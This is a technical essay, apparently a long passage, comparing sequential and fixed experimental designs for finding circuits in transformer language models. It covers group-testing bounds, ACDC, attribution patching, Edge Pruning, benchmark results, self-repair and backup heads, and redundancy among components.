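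Suppose the strongest component changes the score by 1.00 on average, the second strongest by 0.95 and the others by nothing, and that single measurements have a standard deviation of 1. With the fixed design's 100 prompts per component, the difference between the two strongest components' estimated effects has a standard error of 0.14, nearly three times the true difference of 0.05. The fixed design therefore ranks the two correctly only about 64% of the time. With the sequential design's 10,230 prompts for each of the two, the standard error is 0.014 and a wrong ranking is very unlikely. The drawback is that the first stage tests every component on only 10 prompts. A component with an effect of 1.00 will almost certainly pass this stage, but one with an effect of 0.2 would have roughly a one in four chance of being dropped, and the method doesn't test dropped components again.

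*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes successive halving as near-optimal when all the candidates are equally noisy. "Near-optimal" here refers to a limit that Carpentier and Locatelli proved. As *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) states it, the probability of choosing wrongly after T measurements of K candidates cannot in general fall faster than roughly

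exp(−T / (H log K))

where H is larger when the rivals are closer to the best candidate.

Successive halving needs ten rounds to find the strongest of 1,024 components, but nobody has to make a judgement between rounds, because a program compares the averages and discards the lower half. Most circuit studies have a broader aim than finding the strongest component. To find every component whose effect exceeds some cut-off, a researcher has to use the extra prompts on the components near the cut-off, which may not be the strongest.

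### What carries over to a transformer

In a transformer, the researcher already knows from the code how the components are connected and that information flows from earlier layers to later ones. The researcher has no arrows to orient, so the gap between 512 and 10 interventions on a path does not apply here. The researcher still doesn't know which of the possible connections matter for a behaviour, or in what combination.

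Group testing covers the first part of that question, assuming that ablating an important component always has an effect, whatever else the experiment ablates. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) drops this assumption. In its problem, n switches control a single yes/no output, at most d of the switches matter, and the output may depend on those d in any way. For example, the output might change only when two particular switches are off and a third is on. In a network, each switch represents a component that the experiment either leaves alone or ablates.

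Sequential choice helps little here. Suppose a researcher has not tried one on/off combination of some set of d switches, and every result so far has been "no". The output might be "yes" only for that combination, so the researcher cannot finish without trying it. The same is true of a sequential search that makes no random choices. Any such search, and any fixed design, needs at least on the order of 2^d log n experiments. Bshouty and Costa construct fixed designs with about d × 2^d log n experiments, so choosing in sequence can save at most a factor of about d.

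Randomisation somewhat widens the gap between sequential and fixed designs. A randomised sequential search needs about d log n + 2^d experiments if occasional failure is acceptable, while a randomised fixed design still needs at least about 2^d log n. For five relevant components among 1,024, and ignoring constants, that is 82 experiments against 320. Two rounds need about 210. Sequential choice can never save more than a factor of about log n, which is 10 here, and both kinds of design still include the term 2^d, which is 67 million for a circuit of 26 heads. Real networks are presumably easier to search than the worst-case function of 26 switches, but how much easier depends on the networks and can't be derived from the theory.

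Group size also matters. The design with eleven labels removes only 32 of 1,024 components at a time, which is less likely to break the network than removing half. If a researcher trusts only single-component ablations, sequential choice saves little. Someone testing 1,024 components in random order for ten important ones can stop after finding the tenth, but that takes about 932 experiments on average. McMorrow and colleagues prove a related limit for fixed designs, which need at least roughly n/G experiments when only a few of the n components matter and each group has at most G.

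These bounds mostly assume yes/no results, and experiments that give more information can reduce the number needed. McMorrow and colleagues study tests that take an ordered list of items and return the first important one. With such tests, a fixed design of randomly ordered lists needs only k ln(k/δ) experiments to find all k important components with an error probability of at most δ. For ten important components and δ = 5%, that is 53 experiments, regardless of the number of unimportant components. Ablation doesn't identify a component by name, but a logit difference does contain more information than a yes or no. A researcher who records its full value may need fewer experiments than the group-testing bounds suggest, whether the experiments are fixed in advance or chosen sequentially.

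### Fewer experiments or less waiting

Comparing designs by their number of experiments favours sequential ones, because it ignores the time saved by running a fixed battery in parallel. In an example from Ghuge and colleagues, sensors take hours or days to install, so a fully sequential plan is impractical even if it needs the fewest sensors.

The total time is roughly the number of rounds times the time needed to read results and choose experiments, plus the combined running time of the experiments divided by the number of copies of the model. The table compares the sequential and fixed designs for finding ten important components among 1,024 with no chance of error. The times are illustrative, and the sequential search runs one experiment at a time.

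| Conditions | Sequential (88 experiments) | Fixed (352 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds per experiment, 60 seconds to choose, 8 copies | 91 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 seconds per experiment, no time to choose, 8 copies | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes per experiment, 60 seconds to choose, 1 copy | 16 hours | 59 hours |

The first two rows resemble experiments on a small model, with a person or a language model choosing them in the first row and a short program choosing them in the second. In both rows, the fixed battery finishes first, although it runs four times as many experiments. The sequential design finishes first in the third row, where each experiment takes a long time, for instance because the model is very large or has to be retrained.

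The sequential search can take less time than the table shows, because a researcher can search the ten starting groups in parallel. The group with the largest number of important components then determines the number of rounds. If that group has three, the search takes about 25 rounds, which would reduce the time in the first row to about 26 minutes.

The best number of rounds often lies between the extremes. On the path of 1,024 nodes, with 2 seconds per intervention, 60 seconds to choose each round's interventions and a single copy of the system, one round takes 18 minutes, two rounds take three and a half minutes, and ten rounds take a little over 10 minutes.

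## Circuit-discovery methods that test step by step and those that score everything at once

The graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and researchers have written several programs to find the few that matter for a task. Some test connections one after another and let each result affect the next test, while others score every connection in a single pass. Researchers have tried both kinds on the same models and tasks, so the results give some idea of whether step-by-step testing finds better circuits.

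### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the most laborious stage of the workflow they had reconstructed, the repeated patching that strips away unneeded parts. Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming connections one by one. To test a connection, ACDC replaces the signal travelling along it with the signal from a corrupted prompt, while every connection removed so far also carries its corrupted signal. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. ACDC removes the connection for good if

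D(with the connection removed) − D(before the test) < τ

where D is the divergence from the intact model and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets beforehand. Otherwise the connection stays.

The researcher also fixes the order of the tests, so the list of connections to test doesn't depend on any result. Earlier results change only which other connections already carry corrupted signals during each test.

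The effect of removing a connection can depend heavily on which others have already been removed. Suppose that removing either connection A or connection B alone raises the divergence by 0.03, but removing both raises it by 0.50. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC tests A first and removes it. Removing B would now add 0.47, so B stays. If ACDC tested B first, it would remove B and keep A. A program that tested each connection against the intact model would measure an increase of 0.03 both times and remove both, and the resulting circuit would fail. ACDC avoids this mistake because it tests each connection with the earlier removals in place, but this also makes its result depend on the testing order. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower ones, and report that the order affected their results in one case.

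A set of tests fixed in advance would have to be very large to reproduce these, because each test depends on which earlier connections ACDC has removed. When ACDC reaches the twentieth connection, the earlier ones could be in any of 2^19 combinations of kept and removed, or about half a million. For the last of 32,000 connections, the number of possible combinations has more than 9,600 digits. However, ACDC needs only a subtraction and a comparison to decide whether to keep each connection.

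ACDC did well on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. It did badly on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known because other researchers had compiled them from known programs. When Conmy and colleagues replaced signals with zeros instead of corrupted activity, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. The testing procedure was the same, so the improvement came from the choice of replacement, which they made before the first test.

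### Following paths back from the output

Path patching can also run step by step, with earlier results determining which experiments come next. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic version that considers only attention heads. In the first round, the logits are the receiver and every head is a possible sender. The program corrupts each sender's output along its path to the receiver and records the change in the logit difference. Heads with a large enough effect become the receivers in the next round, and the program tests which heads in earlier layers act through them.

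Under a written rule, a head passes if its effect exceeds the average by more than K standard deviations. For early layers, the program raises K by 2/√(layer × heads per layer), so heads far from the receiver must meet a stricter standard. In GPT-2 small, this adds 0.58 at layer 1. The program also ignores a receiver if no effect on it reaches a minimum size. Andersen and colleagues tried four values for K and four for the minimum, then kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 75% of the original logit difference.

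If each experiment involves one sender and one receiver, a fixed set of experiments can replace this search. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the sender is in an earlier layer than the receiver, and 144 paths from a head to the logits. A researcher could run all 9,648 experiments at once. A sequential search that ended with 26 receivers, in layer 7 on average, would run only about 2,300 of them, but it would give no result that the full set lacks, because no experiment changes the conditions of another.

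### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this by estimating each connection's effect from a gradient. Its method, edge attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many connections the network has.

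A forward pass is an ordinary run of the network. The run on the clean prompt gives the clean signal e_clean on every connection, and the run on the corrupted prompt gives e_corr. The backward pass is the calculation that networks use in training. It works out, for every signal at once, how fast the score L would change if that signal changed slightly. The estimate for a connection is then

L(with e_corr patched in) ≈ L(clean) + (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean

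The last term, the attribution score, is the change in the signal multiplied by the rate at which the model's task score changes with that signal. The program ranks the connections by the size of this term and keeps the top k.

The formula is a first-order approximation because it keeps only the linear term of a Taylor series. The estimate is therefore a straight-line extrapolation from the clean signal to the corrupted one, using the slope at the clean signal. Suppose the signal is a single number a and the score is 4a − a². Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the score by 3. The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4, which is a third too high because the slope decreases as a increases.

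Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points along the way. At a = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the slopes are 3.8, 3.4, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, and their average, 3.0, gives the true change. In a network, a researcher can gradually move either the input from one prompt to the other or the activity of one layer at a time. With five points, the first version takes about five passes and the second about five per layer, or 60 for GPT-2 small. No pass depends on the result of another, so both versions still take a single round.

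Attribution patching doesn't work with every metric. The KL divergence that ACDC uses is zero for the intact model and can't go below zero, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every attribution score would then be zero too, so Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" (2023) compared edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks, using circuits that people had found by hand as the correct answers. Attribution patching was better at separating the circuit's connections from the rest on two tasks, and ACDC was better on the third. ACDC tests each connection once, so its number of forward passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially, as the paper says when explaining why ACDC needs so much compute. That is still a lot of passes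 in a large model.

Attribution scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, they explained 27% of the variation in those effects and overstated them about twofold. The method still did well, perhaps because ranking connections takes less precision than measuring their effects. Manually found circuits are also an imperfect standard for judging the method, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who found them may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones.

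### Adjusting all the connections together

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every connection a mask, a number z between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j ]

where y_j is the output of component j on the clean prompt and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted one. A mask of 1 leaves the connection intact, a mask of 0 removes it, and values in between mix the two signals. The model's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks. It tries to keep the output close to that of the full model, with a penalty that pushes more and more masks towards 0. At the end, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

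Edge Pruning is sequential in the strict sense, because each training step starts from the masks that the previous step produced. But every step runs the network with all the masks at their current values and adjusts them all by the same formula, without anyone selecting experiments or the program singling out a connection to test. The important difference from attribution patching is that Edge Pruning recalculates the gradient as connections disappear, while attribution patching calculates it only for the intact model.

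Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a version of the name task with 30 templates. Each method had to remove about 96.6% of the connections in GPT-2 small. The table gives the divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time on one processor.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | not run |
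| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

Using more prompts did not improve attribution patching, so sampling error was not its main problem. Either the straight-line estimates were too inaccurate, or effects measured in the intact model did not predict effects well once most of the connections had been removed. ACDC did much better but took hours, because each of its tests can start only after the previous one finishes. Its divergence was still above 0.69, the value that Bhaskar and colleagues give for choosing between the two names at random.

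Edge Pruning was far more faithful than either of the other two methods. At a different circuit size, it matched ACDC's faithfulness and task performance with 2.65 times fewer connections. Its advantage over ACDC can't come from working in sequence, since both methods do. ACDC makes a permanent decision about each connection in turn, whereas Edge Pruning can lower a connection's mask at one step and raise it later. On two easier tasks, a single-template version of the name task and a task about choosing "he" or "she", the three methods were about equally faithful until they had to remove a very large share of the connections.

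The difference in running times grows in larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million connections at this level of detail, and found a circuit of 1,041 connections for evaluating logical expressions. The circuit answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. At the speed in the table, with 200 prompts, ACDC would need about 26 days to test that many connections, even if each run took no longer than in GPT-2 small, which is about a hundred times smaller.

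### Exact measurements and estimates on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods across four tasks and four models. They measure a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole model on this score. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and its result is the area between its faithfulness curve and 1. Zero is the best possible result. The table shows some of the results on GPT-2 small and on Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion weights.

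| How the method scores connections | GPT-2 small, name task | Qwen-2.5, name task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients over activity | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

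Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all the models and tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still cites that ranking.

Exact patching measures what attribution patching only estimates. It came first on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did far worse than the estimates on Qwen-2.5. It also did badly on a model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, where it scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.73 for attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because exact patching takes so long. More fundamentally, they add, the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. This second problem affects the estimates too, so it can't explain why they did better. If the shortage of prompts does explain it, then for a given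 amount of computing, estimating effects on many prompts worked better than measuring them exactly on a few.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about step-by-step testing. It omits ACDC, and learned masks, the only method compared that updates its background as it goes, were competitive but not the best. The benchmark also gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with between 20% and 100% of the connections make up 80% of the area, so a method can score well without finding a good small circuit. ACDC's circuit for the year task contained about 0.2% of the connections. At that size, a method has to remove nearly every connection at once, and measurements on the intact model are least likely to hold.

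### Searching over whole circuits

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them, a task called symbolic regression. They looked for the components that make the model write a particular operation, such as a sine or a logarithm. Their program, PATCHES, proposes whole circuits instead of testing parts one at a time. It gives each candidate circuit C the cost

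F(C) = |C| + 100 Σ max(0, T − S(C))

where |C| is the number of components, S is a measure of performance, T is the level that the circuit should reach on that measure, and the sum runs over the measures. Falling short of a target by 0.05 therefore costs as much as five extra components.

PATCHES draws 40 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. It repeats this for 250 generations, testing 10,000 candidates in all. The method is adaptive because each generation depends on the results of the one before, though the candidates within a generation are independent of one another.

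The comparison method, iterative patching, starts with the full model and goes through it layer by layer, removing each component whose removal doesn't significantly lower performance. It sweeps backwards and forwards until nothing more changes. Van Breda and Acar ran iterative patching and PATCHES in 24 matching settings. Iterative patching found the larger circuit in 22, tied in one and found the smaller circuit in one. Its circuits averaged 83 components, against 66 for PATCHES. They attribute the difference to early removals that iterative patching cannot undo, which prevent it from finding better combinations later.

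The result suggests that some sequential rules work better than others, but since both methods are adaptive, it is not evidence for or against fixed experiments. PATCHES also evaluated many more circuits than iterative patching, which tests each of the model's roughly 120 components only once per sweep. Some of PATCHES's advantage may come from the extra computing.

A third method in the same study uses a fixed set of measurements. Van Breda and Acar patched each component separately, ranked the components by effect, and then restored them in a fully patched model, starting with the largest effect. For the sine operation, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components to meet the performance targets. In the same setting, iterative patching found a circuit of 56 components and PATCHES found one of 57. Among these studies, this is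 the most direct evidence that testing against an updated background finds smaller circuits than ranking components by their separate effects. But the model is unusual. Its circuits take up between 40% and 78% of the components, and only 13 of the 28 circuits that PATCHES found met all the study's criteria.

### Narrowing the search first

Computing a gradient takes less compute than a careful search, so several researchers have used gradients to shorten the search. Syed and colleagues ran attribution patching on the Python documentation task, then ran ACDC on the remaining connections. This combination recovered the manually identified circuit better than attribution patching alone, and they recommend it as the normal procedure.

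Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined attribution patching with Edge Pruning in the same way. On the name task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the connections removed, the combination took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The divergence from the full model was almost the same, at 0.188 and 0.190. Attribution patching alone took four seconds, but for a circuit of this size it dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, which have low individual scores. The combined method kept all four of these heads because its first stage removed only the connections with very low scores, and Edge Pruning then selected from the rest. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one small model, so the time saved on other tasks or models could be quite different.

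Andersen and colleagues ran a pruning program before path patching. For each head, the program multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the head's activity on clean and corrupted prompts, so heads that behave the same way on both get low scores. On its own, the program kept about 86% of the heads path patching had found in GPT-2 small, but its circuits were always larger for equal performance. Used as a first stage together with an older version of the program, it cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average. The whole procedure took between 60% and 93% less time than path patching on the full model.

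All three combinations share a weakness. The second stage cannot recover a component that the first one discarded, so the first cut-off has to be generous. Researchers can choose that cut-off before they begin and don't need to look at the scores between the stages.

### What updating the background adds

For finding a circuit, then, the evidence favours methods that update the background when only a small part of the network is kept. However, the two most relevant comparisons are both confounded. In the one by Bhaskar and colleagues, attribution patching differed from ACDC both in estimating effects instead of measuring them and in never updating the background. In the symbolic-regression study, the methods used different amounts of computing. A cleaner test would measure every connection exactly against the intact model, run ACDC on the same prompts with the same score, and compare circuits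 of equal size. Syed and colleagues included exact patching in their comparison on the Python documentation task, but found that it needed too much computing for the two tasks on GPT-2 small.

A sequential search can find a more faithful circuit without finding the only possible one. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia language models of different sizes. They sorted words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, and so did circuits from repeated runs within one band. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuit usually helped on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

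Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that do the same job. When several routes can carry a computation, a small difference in the prompts can decide which connection falls below the threshold first, which changes the circuit that every later test starts from. To address this, they run the search several times and keep the connections that most runs select. The runs are independent, so a researcher can do them in parallel. The finding also weakens comparisons that treat a single manually identified circuit as the correct answer, because a method could be scored lower for finding a different circuit that works equally well.

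### Rules, learned policies and people

The methods differ widely in how many rounds they take, but in each case a short rule connects one round to the next.

| Method | Rounds | What happens between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | nothing |
| Path patching in GPT-2 small | at most 12 | compare each effect with a cut-off |
| PATCHES | 250 | shift the distribution towards better candidates |
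| ACDC in GPT-2 small | about 32,000 | compare one difference with τ |
| Edge Pruning | one per training step | adjust every mask by its gradient |

Before the first round, people make the decisions that require judgement, choosing the prompts, their corrupted versions, the score, the replacement values and the threshold. As the two compiled transformers show, a bad choice at this stage can ruin a search even when every step is carried out correctly. Researchers often change these settings after seeing a disappointing circuit, so the project as a whole may be sequential even when the search is automatic. Conmy and colleagues include such repetition in the workflow they describe. A program can also do part of this work. Andersen and colleagues, for example, tried 16 combinations of settings and selected a circuit by a fixed criterion.

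*MechRL* (2026) replaces the written rule with a trained policy that chooses heads one at a time from the 144 in GPT-2 small and sets each chosen head's output to zero. The reward is the damage to the task minus the damage to the model's general ability to predict text, so the policy gains nothing by choosing a head that every task needs. The policy learned from the name task and a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence. On a third task, the Python documentation task, it obtained 96% of the best possible reward when allowed to plan five attempts and keep the best. *MechRL* reports that the policy tended to choose heads that earlier studies had found individually important and to avoid those with backups.

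The result shows that a small trained program can learn which heads are worth ablating and apply this to a new task. Localisation doesn't necessarily need such a program, though, because a researcher can run all 144 single-head ablations in one round and identify the best head with certainty. The program would be more useful for choosing among combinations of heads, or among millions of learned features, where testing every option is infeasible.

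Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, leave more to human judgement. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that expresses their activity as many learned features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. For one prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model used. The features then affect one another linearly, so a program can calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later one without running an experiment for each pair. The program then removes the weakest links and draws the rest as a graph.

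A person then reads the graph, groups related features and chooses interventions to test the apparent mechanism in the original model. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to activate features for Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers replaced those features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This second round of testing is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently.

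The work therefore takes at least two rounds. In the first, a fixed calculation draws the graph and identifies which features matter, without needing any earlier result. In the second, the researchers used a swap to test what those features do. To choose it, they had to recognise that one group of features stood for Texas and predict what the model would output if that group stood for California instead.

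## Backup components and combined effects

Ablating one component at a time is misleading when another component can do the same job. Researchers first saw this on the name task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had identified three name mover heads, which copy the indirect object to the output. Most types of head in the circuit had several members, so they ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path-patching sweep with the three heads still ablated and found other heads that now had a direct effect on the logits. They called the eight strongest backup name mover heads.

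Backup heads provide the strongest technical argument for sequential experiments. Wang and colleagues used a first sweep to identify the name mover heads, then removed them and ran a second sweep, which revealed the backups because the name movers were missing.

In the intact model, four of the backup heads behaved much like name movers, and two others attended equally to both names and copied both. Recording attention weights and copy scores for every head would probably have flagged these six as possible name movers, but it would not have shown that they take over when the main name movers are missing.

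The size of the effect depends on the method. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the logit difference fell by 0.28, or 11%, from 2.57. They replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages, which may explain part of the gap between the two results. When they ablated the name movers and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

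### How much the rest of the network compensates

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two quantities. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the head and let every later component respond. Then

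self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

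Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head.

Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before the final matrix produces the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions, including other components' support for the right answer, are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

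Self-repair can also come from components that normally oppose the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the logit difference on the name task. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it reduces the prediction that "love" comes next. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the earlier layers predict the name less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. This head and a similar one, 11.10, account for 39% of the self-repair on the name task, and they work differently from the backup heads.

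*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these contributions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. When the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads were ablated, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the drop. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from changes in the remaining heads and MLP layers, which leaves 0.14 for the final division.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea that spare components switch on when others fail. They studied how models judge statements true or false, and treated an intervention on an important component, the core, as a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core is intact. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much a later component r contributed to the right answer, and found that its contribution was close to a straight line:

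E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −0.5. In the intact model, r contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so ablating it has no effect and it looks irrelevant. When the core is ablated, its signal is gone and r contributes 0.5. The way r responds to the core is the same in both cases, and ablating the core only makes it visible.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and similar small units in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 68 responded reliably to the dose. Lines fitted to three doses predicted most of the variation at the doses in between. Response strength also correlated with a measure calculated from the weights alone (rank correlation 0.73). A researcher could therefore measure these responses in a known core with a few doses fixed in advance. However, the sample included only units whose output weights favoured or opposed words for "true" and "false".

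Some compensation also happens without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just added. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution, so ablating one layer probably also changes the next layer's output. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to newer models.

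Incomplete self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. So even a large underestimate of a component's effect rarely changes whether it seems important, unless it is near the cut-off. But compensation can be almost complete on a narrow task, as with the name movers.

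### "A or B" and "A and B"

Suppose a model gives the right answer if at least one of two components, A and B, has the right signal. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this case with one in which the model needs both. In the table, "remove" means patching corrupted activity into a clean run, "restore" means patching clean activity into a corrupted run, and 1 means the model gives the right answer.

| Experiment | A or B | A and B |
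|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A | 1 | 0 |
| Restore B | 1 | 0 |
| Restore both | 1 | 1 |

In the "or" case, removing either component alone changes nothing, so a sweep of single removals misses both. Removing both together destroys the behaviour. A sweep of single restorations finds both, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back. In the "and" case, single removals find both components and single restorations find neither.

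Running both sweeps therefore finds A and B in each case and shows which case it is. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus one clean and one corrupted run. The researcher can choose all these runs beforehand, so redundancy between two components does not by itself require follow-up experiments.

In the "or" case, ACDC drops whichever component it tests first, so if it starts with A, it returns B alone. In the "and" case, it keeps both. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on a one-layer transformer with two heads that together compute an "or", and none of the methods found both heads.

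*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) derives the same limit for any circuit made of "and" gates, "or" gates and gates that add their inputs. Removal finds all the inputs to the "and" and adding gates, but not all the inputs to the "or" gates. For an "or" gate, step-by-step removal leaves a working circuit but does not show that A could replace B. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would expose the omission, because removing B breaks the circuit but not the full model, which still works through A.

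Patching in both directions is not enough for every arrangement. Suppose the model needs (A or B) and (C or D).

| Arrangement | Remove one component | Restore one component |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | no effect | answer returns |
| A and B | answer lost | no effect |
| (A or B) and (C or D) | no effect | no effect |

Removing A leaves B in place, and restoring A leaves both C and D corrupted. Removing or restoring one component at a time therefore misses all four. To see any effect, the researcher has to change two components in the same run, for example by removing A and B or restoring A and C. A circuit with backups at more than one stage could have this form.

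### Testing combinations one by one

The table shows how long it would take to test every group of heads of a given size. The times are illustrative and assume 2 seconds per experiment and eight copies of the model.

| Heads ablated together | Possible groups among 144 heads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 36 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 43 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 34 hours |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 50 days |
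| Any number | 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43 | impossible |

A fixed set of experiments that ablates every pair and triple of heads in GPT-2 small might still miss the backup name movers. If a backup takes over only when all three name movers are missing, its effect appears only when an experiment ablates all four heads together. If it takes over more gradually, ablating a pair or triple may show a weaker effect.

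A follow-up needs far fewer experiments. Gong and colleagues assume the researcher has already identified the three name movers. They ablate each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With two reference runs, this takes 284 evaluations per prompt. A battery would need to test 17 million groups of four heads to cover every possible set of three name movers.

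The ranking's score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.941. Single ablation in the intact model scored 0.603, and the best of the other methods that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as removing the name movers, the average score fell to 0.40. The follow-up therefore works only if the first round identifies the right heads.

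Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can be identical for a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component, so no analysis of those measurements could tell the two apart. The proof shows that a battery of only such measurements is not enough, but it does not apply to a fixed battery that ablates many components at once.

### Recovering combinations from fixed masks

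A mask specifies which components an experiment ablates. Suppose each mask ablates each head with probability one half, independently of the others. All three name movers are then missing from one experiment in eight, or about 250 out of 2,000. In about half of those 250, a given backup is missing too. A researcher can compare the two halves to estimate the backup's effect when the name movers are missing. The researcher has to know which heads are name movers to make this comparison, but not to choose the masks, so the follow-up can be done by analyzing stored results.

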